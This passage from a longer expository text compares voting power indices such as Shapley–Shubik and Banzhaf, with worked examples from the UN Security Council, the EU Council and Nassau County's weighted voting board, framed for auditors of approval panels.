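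The Shapley–Shubik index requires the approvers' values to add up to 1. For the Banzhaf measure, *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley, 1979) instead requires a total equal to the number of pivotal positions divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average number of approvers who are pivotal in a random vote. An auditor who uses the Shapley–Shubik index therefore accepts that every panel has the same total power, however hard it is to get anything approved. The Banzhaf axiom avoids this, but it assumes that counting pivotal positions is the right approach, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that.

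Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano looked for more transparent conditions in *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), and found sets of axioms for the two indices that differ in only one. The Shapley–Shubik version of that axiom, as Haimanko describes it, requires that when a minimal winning coalition stops being enough to win, its members' total loss of power equals everyone else's total gain. Suppose a 2-of-3 panel of A, B and C decides that B and C can no longer approve anything without A. On the Shapley–Shubik index, B and C each fall from 1/3 to 1/6 and A rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so the losses and gains match. On the Banzhaf measure, B and C each fall from 1/2 to 1/4 and A rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Each member gains or loses exactly one pivotal position, so the combined loss is twice the gain and the total falls.

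For an approval panel, the second description seems more natural. B and C can no longer authorise anything as a pair, and there is no reason for A to gain as much as they lose combined.

Blocs give another reason to prefer the Banzhaf measure. If two approvers start voting as one, their bloc's Banzhaf measure equals the sum of their separate measures. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each approver's measure is 1/2, and the sum of 1 is correct because the bloc decides every vote. The Shapley–Shubik values add up to only 2/3, so they understate the pair's combined power. *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* gives a set of axioms that only the Banzhaf index meets. One of them is a related condition that any pair's total power must equal the power of some single voter under some rule. The addition works only for pairs, since the measures of all three approvers under a 2-of-3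 rule add up to 1.5, above the maximum of 1.

Haimanko defends the Shapley–Shubik index with axioms that do not assume the approvers' power adds up to 1. The main axiom requires that, at least under certain rules without veto players, an approver's power equal the average of their power when each approver in turn drops out and the quota stays the same. In the panel of A, B, C and D with a quota of 6, A's Shapley–Shubik index is 0 if A drops out, 1/2 if B or C drops out, and 2/3 if D drops out. The average over these four cases is 5/12, which is A's index with everyone present. With the Banzhaf measure, the average is 0.4375, but A's power with everyone present is 0.625.

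This makes the index more attractive to someone who worries about random absences. But Haimanko's axioms imply a total of 1 without assuming it, so the index still gives the same values for a 3-of-5 rule as for a 5-of-5 rule.

None of this supports the rescaled Banzhaf index as an absolute measure. Rescaling breaks the transfer axiom, and the resulting index is no longer a probability. Turnovec and colleagues give an example in which a voter appears to gain by giving up votes. Five voters have 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the quota is 9. The largest voter's rescaled Banzhaf index is about 47 percent. If this voter permanently gives up one vote, the index rises to 50 percent, although the voter's probability of being pivotal falls from 9/16 to 8/16. The index rises because the three smallest voters become null players, which leaves the largest with a bigger share of a smaller total. The largest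 voter's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 55 to 50 percent.

Some less common indices can rank voters in the wrong order. The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices count only minimal winning coalitions. With votes of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the voter with 20 belongs to two of these coalitions and each voter with 15 belongs to three. The Holler–Packel index therefore assigns more power to a voter with 15 votes than to the one with 20. Napel thinks such results may reveal something about the rule, but they are a poor basis for telling approvers how much say they have.

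### The United Nations Security Council

The two main indices give very different results for the Security Council. A resolution needs nine yes votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting no. Napel writes this rule as 7 votes for each permanent member, 1 for each of the other ten, and a quota of 39. This assumes that abstaining counts as voting no, although the Council doesn't treat its permanent members that way in practice.

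A winning coalition must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 of these, and every permanent member is pivotal in all of them. An elected member is pivotal in only 84 of them, those that include exactly three other elected members.

| Measure | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% |
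| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.65% |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| Preventive power | 1 | 0.099 |
| Power to initiate | 0.027 | 0.003 |

A permanent member has about 105 times as much power as an elected member on the Shapley–Shubik index, but only about ten times as much on the other indices. The ten elected members together have less than 2 percent of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 16 percent on the Banzhaf index. Most of the gap comes from votes in which nearly everyone agrees. The Shapley–Shubik index assigns a probability of 1/15 to the case where all 14 other members vote yes. A permanent member is pivotal in that case, which adds 6.7 percentage points to its score, about 36 times an elected member's entire score. Under the Banzhaf measure, the same case has a probability of 1 in 16,384.

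Both indices describe the rule correctly, and both rank the permanent members first. Napel points out that the two always rank voters the same way under a rule with a single set of weights, but can rank them differently when a rule has several conditions. Suppose an action needs approval from at least two of four engineers and at least 3 votes from a management group in which a director has 2 votes and three managers have 1 each. The Banzhaf measure gives an engineer slightly more power than a manager (0.188 to 0.172), while the Shapley–Shubik index gives the manager more (10.5 percent to 9.3 percent). An auditor who reports only one of these rankings should explain why that index suits the panel.

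The Council's power to act is 848/32,768, or 2.6 percent. Under its original rule, which required seven of 11 members, including all five permanent ones, it was 2.8 percent. Both figures fit Coleman's pessimistic view of the Council, but both are calculated on the assumption that each member votes no half the time. If each member independently votes yes with a probability of 0.9, the present Council passes 59 percent of proposals.

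### When approvers usually say yes

An approver's propensity, written p, is the assumed or measured probability that they vote yes. When measuring one approver's power, the Banzhaf measure sets p to one half for everyone else on the panel. This measures what the rule allows when nothing is known about the voters, and Leech stresses that using one half is not a claim that people vote at random. De Raaij and colleagues trace the use of other probabilities to Guillermo Owen in 1972.

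The k-of-n calculation from the previous section extends to any propensity. If the others vote independently with the same p, an approver is pivotal with probability:

C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 people who approve. The rest of the formula is the probability that those people approve and the remaining n − k refuse. For three approvers, the formula gives these values:

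| Rule | Probability of being pivotal, p = 0.5 | Probability of being pivotal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The 2-of-3 rule makes each approver pivotal most often at p = 0.5, but the 3-of-3 rule does so at p = 0.9, because any two approvers usually approve and leave the decision to the third. The comparison at the start of this section also reverses at p = 0.9, where an approver is pivotal with probability 0.049 under a 3-of-5 rule and 0.656 under a 5-of-5 rule. The 5-of-5 rule makes each approver pivotal more often than the 3-of-5 rule whenever p is above about 0.71.

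If each member of the Security Council independently votes yes with probability p = 0.9, a permanent member would be pivotal in about 66 percent of votes and an elected member in about one in 28,000. The choice of p can therefore matter more than the choice between the two classical indices. For supermajority rules, de Raaij and colleagues propose setting p equal to the quota to solve a problem that arose on New York's county boards.

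An approver who is often pivotal may still rarely block a request. Under the 2-of-3 rule with p = 0.9, each approver is pivotal for 18 percent of requests but refuses only a tenth of those, so their refusal decides the outcome for 1.8 percent of all requests. Preventive power also depends on p once the analyst weights each winning coalition by its probability. For an approver under this rule, it falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.17 at p = 0.9. A veto player's preventive power is 1 at every p above zero, so the analyst can safely report it without knowing how the others will vote.

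When approvers have a high propensity to approve, the value of a stolen account depends on which outcome the outsider wants. Suppose the outsider with £1 million at stake faces a 5-of-5 panel with p = 0.9. Controlling one vote is worth about £131,000 if the outsider wants approval, but £1.18 million if they want a refusal. At p = 0.5, the two values are the same.

Approvers may also differ in how strict they are. On a 2-of-3 panel, suppose two approvers say yes 95 percent of the time and the third says yes half the time. The strict approver is pivotal only when the other two disagree, which happens for 9.5 percent of requests. Each lenient approver is pivotal for 50 percent of requests. The strict approver therefore has the least chance of changing the result, even though each approver has one vote.

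A high propensity to say yes also makes a null player look more successful. If two approvers on a 2-of-3 panel form a bloc, the third has no power. When the bloc and the third approver each say yes independently 90 percent of the time, the third is on the winning side for 82 percent of requests, compared with 50 percent when each says yes half the time. Felsenthal and Machover, following the political theorist Brian Barry, call this kind of success luck.

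#### A shared but unknown propensity

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, treated voters' propensities to vote yes as uncertain. If each voter's propensity is drawn separately at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, each voter's chance of voting yes averages one half and the result is the Banzhaf measure. If all voters share a single propensity drawn in the same way, the result is the Shapley–Shubik index.

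For a k-of-n rule, one can check the second result by averaging the pivotal probability over all values of p:

∫₀¹ C(n − 1, k − 1) pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = C(n − 1, k − 1) × (k − 1)! (n − k)! / n! = 1/n

For the three rules in the table, the functions to average are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p², and each averages 1/3. This result can also be found without calculus. If the shared propensity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the number of yes votes among the other n − 1 approvers is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. Only one of these n possibilities makes the approver pivotal, so the probability is 1/n, or 1/3 with three approvers.

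The Shapley–Shubik index can then be read as the probability that an approver is pivotal when all approvers respond to the same features of a request and the auditor has no idea how favourable those features are. This reading involves no prize or queue of voters. Approvers who read the same request probably respond alike to some extent, so a shared propensity to approve is often more realistic than independent ones. It is harder to accept that this propensity is uniformly distributed, because that makes requests that everyone is almost certain to reject as common as requests that everyone is almost certain to approve, and on many panels most requests are routine.

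Where approval records exist, the auditor can use them instead, but a single average may mislead. Suppose 90 percent of requests are routine and have a propensity of 0.99, while the rest are doubtful and have a propensity of 0.3. The overall approval rate per vote is 0.921, which gives a pivotal probability of 0.146 under a 2-of-3 rule. Calculating the two groups separately and weighting them by their share of requests gives 0.060, about 70 percent of which comes from the doubtful requests. Separating requests by type also shows whether an approver can affect the outcome in the cases that matter. The later discussion of tests against voting records covers what is known about real voters' propensities.

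### Which measure to use

The table matches common audit questions with the measures in this section.

| Audit question | Measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can this approver ever change a result? | Exact count of pivotal positions | A zero identifies a null player, but a zero from random sampling does not |
| How much of what the panel approves could this approver have stopped? | Preventive power | A value of 1 means a veto, not the ability to approve alone |
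| When the panel refuses, how often would this approver's yes have changed the result? | Power to initiate | It has nothing to do with who makes the proposal |
| How easily does the panel approve anything? | Power of the body to act | The result depends heavily on p |
| How often is this approver pivotal, judging from the rule alone? | Banzhaf measure | It assumes that the others are independently as likely to refuse as to approve |
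| How often is this approver pivotal, given past approval rates? | Pivotal probability at the measured propensities | Separate routine requests from doubtful ones |
| How often is this approver pivotal if everyone responds alike but nobody knows how favourably? | Shapley–Shubik index | Equal approvers score 1/n at every quota |
| How does one rule divide influence among the approvers? | Banzhaf index | Do not compare these shares across rules |
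| Has a new rule given someone more influence? | Banzhaf measure, preventive power and power to initiate | The three may move in different directions |
| Who can demand concessions in return for a yes? | Shapley–Shubik index, or the nucleolus for dividing a fixed sum | Approvers must be able to bargain |
| Which stolen account would help an attacker most? | Banzhaf measure, or pivotal probability if p is known | When p is not 0.5, forcing an approval and forcing a refusal have different values |

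## Finding votes without power in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where each member state has one minister, passes EU laws together with the European Parliament. It grew out of the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, which began work in 1958 with six members. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass, a rule written as [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

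Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other states' yes votes came to exactly 11. But each of the other five had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11, and Luxembourg was a null player. A quota of 11 or 13 would have given it some power.

The minimal winning coalitions were the three large states together, or any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg never changes a result, so it can be left out of the count. The other five states can form seven winning coalitions. Each large state is pivotal in five of these, and Belgium and the Netherlands in three each.

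| State | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

For the three large states, power almost matches votes, so checking only the heaviest members would have revealed nothing odd.

### A second route to a decision

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer, 2018) shows that Luxembourg, the textbook example of a null player, was a null player under only one of the Council's rules. That rule required 12 votes and applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In policy areas that did not require a Commission proposal, a decision needed 12 votes from at least four of the six states.

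The three large states could not meet the second condition alone, but they could with Luxembourg, which made Luxembourg pivotal in one coalition. Belgium and the Netherlands each gained one coalition too, since either could also be the fourth state. For each state, there were 32 ways the other five could vote. Luxembourg was now pivotal in one of these instead of none, Belgium and the Netherlands in seven each instead of six, and each large state in nine instead of ten. This gave Luxembourg a Banzhaf index of 2.4 percent and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1.7 percent.

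Luxembourg could also block constitutional measures and Council amendments to Commission proposals, because both required unanimity. Every state had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. In 1966, after a French boycott of Council meetings, the members reached a compromise that, according to Mayer, gave each of them an informal veto where vital national interests were at stake. The textbook calculation is correct for the rule it uses, but it poorly describes Luxembourg's position in the Council as a whole.

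An auditor can make the same mistake with an approval panel. An approver who is a null player for ordinary requests may have a veto over urgent ones, or the other way round. The auditor therefore has to list every route to approval, calculate each approver's power under each one, and find out how often people use each route.

#### Luxembourg and its neighbours

Mayer also questions whether the six states voted independently. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, known together as Benelux, already had a customs union and often took a common position. In Mayer's model, they first decide by majority among themselves, then cast their five votes together. The Council's rule becomes [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], so any three of the four players can pass a proposal.

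Benelux is pivotal in the Council with probability 3/8, and each of its members is pivotal within Benelux with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives each member a Banzhaf measure of 3/16, or 0.1875.

| State | Banzhaf measure, separate votes | Banzhaf measure, Benelux bloc | Shapley–Shubik index, separate votes | Shapley–Shubik index, Benelux bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 23.3% | 23.3% |
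| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 15% | 10% |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.1875 | 0% | 10% |

An auditor checking whether the bloc reduces the voting power of its larger members will get a different answer from each measure. Luxembourg gains on both, but nobody loses on the Banzhaf measure, while on the Shapley–Shubik index the gain comes entirely from Belgium and the Netherlands.

The model makes the strong assumption that an outvoted Benelux member always votes with the bloc. For example, if Belgium and Luxembourg oppose a proposal that the Netherlands supports, the Dutch minister has to vote against it. Mayer offers good evidence of close cooperation, including an article of the Community's founding treaty that expressly allowed the Benelux union, but it doesn't show that outvoted members always voted that way.

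Mayer's other model is less convincing. Pairs of states begin talking in a random order, and the pair whose conversation first connects a winning coalition shares the credit. The model gives Luxembourg about 10 percent of the power. But if every state can talk to every other, it gives some power to any null player unless there is a dictator, so the result is weak evidence about Luxembourg in particular.

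### The rule since 2014

The present rule has applied since November 2014. A proposal passes if at least 55 percent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, vote for it and those states have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It also passes if no more than three states withhold support, whatever their populations.

*The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* (Ehin, 2025) lists three alternatives to the Council's ordinary voting rule. When a proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the states condition rises to 72 percent, or 20 states. Sensitive matters such as foreign policy and the admission of new members require unanimity, and procedural decisions need a simple majority of 14 states. The index values below refer to the ordinary rule, as nearly all published values do. They describe the rule rather than daily practice,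 because ministers settle most matters by consensus without a formal vote.

The table combines figures from two studies. Kovács and colleagues used 2023 populations, while Petróczy and Csató used 2022 populations and calculated only the Shapley–Shubik index.

| State | Population share, 2023 | Banzhaf index, 2023 | Shapley–Shubik index, 2023 | Population share, 2022 | Shapley–Shubik index, 2022 |
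|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81% | 12.21% | 18.14% | 18.59% | 17.87% |
| France | 15.18% | 10.08% | 13.60% | 15.16% | 13.60% |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.21% | 6.64% | 8.41% | 6.84% |
| Romania | 4.25% | 3.94% | 3.81% | 4.25% | 3.83% |
| Belgium | 2.62% | 3.08% | 2.62% | 2.60% | 2.62% |
| Austria | 2.03% | 2.76% | 2.21% | 2.00% | 2.19% |
| Ireland | 1.16% | 2.30% | 1.59% | 1.13% | 1.56% |
| Luxembourg | 0.15% | 1.75% | 0.85% | 0.14% | 0.85% |
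| Malta | 0.12% | 1.74% | 0.83% | 0.12% | 0.83% |

No member state is a null player now. Luxembourg's share of power is larger than its share of the population on both indices because it counts as one state out of 27, just as Germany does. Germany has about 157 times as many people as Malta, but only 22 times as much power on the Shapley–Shubik index and 7 times as much on the Banzhaf index.

The indices differ so much for Germany because they weight large coalitions differently. When at least 15 other states vote yes, the states condition is already met, so a state can be pivotal only through its population, which favours large states. The probability of this situation is 44 percent under the Shapley–Shubik index and 28 percent under the Banzhaf measure.

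Both studies ignore the all-but-three rule when calculating the indices. On the 2022 figures, the rule changes only 21 of the 134 million possible coalitions from losing to winning, and Petróczy and Csató cite earlier work that compares its effect on the indices to rounding errors. Ignoring the rule is reasonable for an index that treats approval and refusal symmetrically, but an auditor should be careful about doing the same. The rule changes the result in about one vote in 6.4 million if each state independently votes yes with a probability of one half, but in about one in 600 if that probability is 0.9.

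#### When states vote together

Kovács and colleagues also calculated the power of groups of states that might vote as blocs. If France and Germany did so, their joint Shapley–Shubik index would be 41.1 percent, up from a total of 31.7 percent when they vote separately. Their share of Banzhaf power would fall from 22.3 to 18.4 percent because the other states' combined Banzhaf measure would rise. France and Germany would be no less able to change a result, since the bloc's Banzhaf measure equals the sum of their separate measures.

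If the Visegrád Group (the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia) voted as a bloc, it would have more power than Germany on the Banzhaf index but less on the Shapley–Shubik index. The group has only 14 percent of the EU's population, but it counts as four states.

### When new members make old ones stronger

When a voting body admits a new member, some existing members can gain power, even though one would expect all of them to lose it. Brams and Affuso (1976) showed this in *Power and size* and called it the paradox of new members. The Council was one of their real-world examples.

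When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, the Community gave its members new weights. According to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, the large states went from 4 votes to 10 and Luxembourg from 1 to 2. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent. But the quota was now 41 and the four large states together had 40 votes, so Luxembourg could supply the last vote they needed. It could do the same for any three large states joined by Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg was therefore pivotal in five of the 256 ways the other eight states could vote, up from none before the change.

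Greece joined in 1981 with 5 votes, and the quota rose to 45. Luxembourg then had exactly as much power as Denmark, although Denmark had 3 votes and Luxembourg had 2. Denmark's extra vote could matter only if the states voting yes among the other eight had exactly 42 votes. Seven of the eight had 5 or 10 votes each and Ireland had 3, so the total always ended in 0, 3, 5 or 8.

*The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) describes smaller examples from Brams and Affuso that show two ways the paradox can arise. In one, three voters have 3, 2 and 2 votes and the quota is 5, so the largest voter has a veto. A fourth voter with 1 vote joins, and the quota stays at 5. The two voters with 2 votes can now win with the newcomer's help, so the largest voter loses its veto. Each 2-vote voter's Banzhaf index rises from 20 to 25 percent, and its Banzhaf measure rises from 1/4 to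 3/8.

In the second example, the quota is a simple majority, which is 4 votes before the newcomer arrives and 5 afterwards. At first, any two of the three voters can win together, so all have equal power. After the change, the two voters with 2 votes each no longer have enough votes between them to win, while the largest voter can still win with either of them. The largest voter's Banzhaf index rises from 33 to 42 percent, although it never needs the newcomer's vote.

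Drouvelis and colleagues tested both examples in a laboratory with 160 students, who bargained in groups over how to divide 120 points and received money for the points they won. Average earnings changed in the direction the paradox implies. Because the students were dividing a prize, the results are better evidence about bargaining than about influence over a yes-or-no decision. *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2010) also reports the paradox in a bargaining model of past EU enlargements.

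#### A Council of 33 or 36

Kovács and colleagues examined how voting power would change if six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, followed by Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. After the Western Balkan countries joined, bringing the Council to 33 members, the smallest current members would gain power and the largest would lose it. Montenegro, with about the same population as Malta, would have 1.80 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index. That is more than Malta's 1.74 percent today, even though six more members would share the total.

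This happens because the six newcomers would add only 3.9 percent to the EU's population, leaving the population condition about as hard to meet as before, but would raise the number of states required from 15 to 19. Rounding accounts for part of the increase. Fifty-five percent of 33 is 18.15, which the rule rounds up to 19, or 57.6 percent of the members. The present requirement of 15 out of 27 is 55.6 percent.

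The paradox disappears with 36 members. The number of states required would rise to only 20, again 55.6 percent of the members, while the population would be 14.5 percent larger than today's. Every present member would lose some of its share of power. Germany's Banzhaf index would fall from 12.2 to 10.1 percent, and Ukraine would have the fifth-highest index, at 5.4 percent, just ahead of Poland.

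These shares do not show whether Malta would be pivotal more often in a Council of 33.

Departures can have equally odd effects. Petróczy and Csató note that several studies found that Brexit mainly helped the large states, while an earlier study found that the next departure would help the small ones. Rounding is again part of the reason. When the United Kingdom left, the number of states required fell from 16 out of 28 to 15 out of 27. If another state left, it would stay at 15, out of 26.

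An auditor should therefore recalculate everyone's power whenever a panel gains or loses a member, even if the written rule stays the same. Percentage rules need particular care, because adding one approver may or may not raise the number of approvals required.

### What happens when the thresholds change

Petróczy and Csató recalculated the Shapley–Shubik index for population thresholds of 51 to 80 percent and for thresholds of 11 to 20 member states. They stopped at 80 percent because Germany would nearly have a veto above that level.

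Raising the population threshold or lowering the states threshold nearly always increases Germany's power, and raising the states threshold increases Malta's. The Netherlands and Romania, with about 4 percent of the population each, have almost the same power whatever the thresholds are. With the states threshold at its present level, Poland's power rises, levels off, rises again and then falls as the population threshold increases. Petróczy and Csató suggest that this happens because no other state is close to Poland in size, so a coalition that loses Poland cannot easily replace it.

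They also calculated Coleman's power of the body to act, the share of all coalitions that are winning. It is 13.2 percent under the present rule. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60 percent. This would lower the population threshold, but proposals would be harder to pass because they would need 17 of the 27 states, two more than now. The share of winning coalitions would fall to 8.4 percent. Power would also shift strongly towards the small states. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has equal power, would fall by more than 43 percent.

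Other changes would barely alter the division of power but make decisions much easier or harder. The table gives the combinations that minimize the largest percentage drop in any state's Shapley–Shubik index from its present value.

| Population threshold | States required | Share of coalitions that win | Largest relative loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.2% |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 2.0% |
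| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | Poland, 2.5% |
| 65% (present rule) | 15 | 13.2% | none |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | Romania, 3.2% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | Austria, 3.2% |

Both thresholds move in the same direction in every row except the one that still requires 15 states, so the effects on large and small states largely cancel out. The share of winning coalitions falls by a factor of seven between the first row and the last, but no state's index is more than about 3 percent below its present value.

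Changing the current voting rule is politically difficult because every change would cause some states to lose power. Petróczy and Csató found that any rule that lets a larger share of coalitions win would reduce the power of either most states or the states that together hold most of the EU's population.

### The square root of the population

How much power each state should have is a separate question. Penrose argued that a state's power should grow with the square root of its population. His argument begins with a single citizen in a national vote.

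Suppose a country has N voters, where N is an odd number, and a simple majority decides. A citizen is pivotal only if the others split evenly. Write 2j for the number of other voters. If each of them votes yes or no independently with equal chance, the probability of an even split is:

(2j)! / (j! × j! × 2²ʲ)

With five voters, j is 2 and the probability is 0.375, the same as the Banzhaf measure under a 3-of-5 rule. For large numbers, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, use Stirling's approximation for factorials, which turns the formula into:

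1 / √(πj) ≈ √(2 / (πN))

A citizen's probability of being pivotal is about 0.08 with 101 voters and 0.008 with 10,001. Each citizen is therefore about a tenth as likely to be pivotal in a population 100 times as large.

The Council adds a second stage. If each minister votes as the majority at home wishes, a citizen can change the Council's decision only by being pivotal in the national vote while the state is pivotal in the Council. The probability of both is the citizen's probability of being pivotal at home multiplied by the state's Banzhaf measure. Since the citizen's probability falls with the square root of the state's population, the Banzhaf measure has to rise with that square root for citizens of all states to have equal influence.

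Życzkowski and Słomczyński also give an example of how votes proportional to population can produce a result that most people oppose. Suppose most people in Malta support a proposal, Italians support it by 30 million to 29 million, and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. The Italian minister votes yes on behalf of all 59 million Italians, including the 29 million who oppose the proposal, so Italy and Malta outweigh Spain. Yet fewer than 31 million people support the proposal and at least 72 million oppose it. If people vote independently, the typical gap between majority and minority grows only with the square root of the population.

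By this standard, the present rule favours both the largest and the smallest states. The right-hand column below shows the square roots of the 2023 population shares, rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

| State | Banzhaf index under the present rule | Share by square root of population |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Spain | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Poland | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Romania | 3.9% | 4.8% |
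| Belgium | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Ireland | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Croatia | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Malta | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Germany gains from the population condition and Malta from the states condition, while medium-sized states gain little from either.

#### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population works only with the right quota. In *Voting in the European Union*, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) proposed a single condition with square-root weights and a quota of 62 percent. The press called it the Jagiellonian Compromise, after the university in Kraków where both worked.

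To find the best quota, Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, divided each state's Banzhaf index by its share of the votes and plotted the ratio against the quota for the 25 states that were then members. All 25 curves crossed near 62 percent, so at that quota every state's share of power almost equalled its share of the votes. For the 27 members after the next enlargement, which included the United Kingdom but not Croatia, the best quota was 61.4 percent. At that quota, Germany would have had 9.55 percent of the votes and 9.54 percent of the power, and Malta 0.66 percent of each.

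For a union of M states, Życzkowski and Słomczyński later derived an approximate formula for the best quota, averaged over many possible distributions of population:

1/2 + 1/√(πM)

The formula gives about 61 percent for 27 states and approaches one half as the number of states grows. The method could help a panel whose members represent groups of different sizes, but the formula is an average, so the panel's designers would still need to calculate the indices for their own weights.

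Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, found that even with the best quotas, the EU's present voting rule and the one before it remain far from the square-root distribution. Several smaller organisations have used square-root voting, including the International Mycological Association and the Canadian Geoscience Council.

#### Whether citizens vote independently

The square-root rule depends heavily on the assumption that citizens vote independently and are as likely to vote yes as no. Życzkowski and Słomczyński acknowledge that if everyone in a country always agreed, a citizen's influence would be inversely proportional to the country's population, so states should have power in proportion to population.

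This conclusion holds even without complete agreement. If all N voters in a country share the same unknown probability of voting yes, as in Straffin's account of the Shapley–Shubik index, each is pivotal with probability 1/N. In a country of a million voters, that is one in a million, compared with about one in 1,250 if they vote independently.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that correlations differ between issues and change over time, so it would be hard to build a better model into a permanent rule. That is a fair reason to ignore the particular opinions of today's voters, but a weaker one to assume no correlation at all. People in the same country share news, parties and economic interests, and even a modest shared leaning makes an exact tie among millions of voters much less likely.

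Petróczy and Csató prefer the other standard. They rely on a model by Kurz, Maaser and Napel in which opinions are correlated within each country but independent between countries, and each minister takes the position of the median voter at home. Citizens then have equal influence if the states' Shapley–Shubik indices are proportional to their populations. Under the present rule, 20 states have more power than this standard would give them, but together they have only a quarter of the EU's population.

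Germany has slightly too little power if the Shapley–Shubik index should match population, but too much if the Banzhaf index should match the square root of population. Poland and Romania have too little power by either standard, and Malta has too much.

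## Setting weights to match power on New York's county boards

To give each member of a panel a chosen amount of power, someone must find votes and a quota that produce it. Counties in New York State have attempted this since the 1960s, and courts have examined their attempts in unusual detail. Much of the litigation concerned Nassau County, on Long Island, where the Board of Supervisors had used weighted votes since 1917. The board had six members: two from the town of Hempstead and one each from the towns of Oyster Bay and North Hempstead and the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove.

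In 1964 the board's rule was [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. Any two of the three heaviest members could pass a proposal, since the lightest such pair had 59 votes. Any one of them voting with all three lighter members had at most 56. The rule was effectively a 2-of-3 vote among Hempstead's two supervisors and Oyster Bay's, and the other three supervisors were null players. North Hempstead had 18 percent of the votes but no more power than Glen Cove, which had less than 2 percent.

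Textbooks and court decisions give different voting weights for Nassau County because the county changed the weights. The later figures below come from *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York that recounts the whole dispute.

| Year | Hempstead | Oyster Bay | North Hempstead | Long Beach | Glen Cove | Majority quota | Total votes |
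|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 31 and 31 | 28 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 58 | 115 |
| 1972 | 35 and 35 | 32 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 71 | 130 |
| 1982 | 30 and 28 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 6 | 65 | 108 |

A state court found in 1968 that Hempstead's supervisors had less than half of the board's votes, which matches none of these rows. In the 1964 figures, they have 62 out of 115, so the 1964 rule may not have been in force in later years.

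### How a power index became a legal standard

Banzhaf's 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, used Nassau County as evidence because supervisors' power there wasn't proportional to their votes. Giving supervisors votes in proportion to population is fair only if their power is proportional to their votes.

The argument reached New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors of the County of Washington* (1967). Residents of Washington and Saratoga counties had challenged their boards' plans for weighted voting. Banzhaf took part as a friend of the court, and the majority adopted his test. It reasoned that a legislator who represents 60 percent of the people and casts 60 percent of the votes has all the power when a simple majority decides. A plan would also be invalid if a legislator who represents 5 percent of the people could never cast a decisive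 vote. Ideally, that legislator should be decisive as often as a member of a 20-person board in which each member has one vote.

The court considered only the power legislators have through their votes. In *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, Walther (1976) quotes the court's reply to the concern that members with more votes would also have more influence over their colleagues. The court found nothing unconstitutional in this, because some members of every legislature have more influence than others through expertise, wealth or reputation.

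*Iannucci* also put the burden of proof on the counties. Courts usually defer to a legislature's considered judgment that its acts are constitutional, but a board could not form such a judgment about voting power without a computer analysis, so it had to produce one. The decision was four to three. Breitel noted in dissent that the majority had not held weighted voting unconstitutional in itself, or even found that these two plans strayed too far from equality. The majority worried that such cases would draw judges into a "mathematical quagmire". A judge might have to decide whether to believe an expert. In *Dobish v. State*, the judge accepted a witness's computer analyses after hearing him at length.

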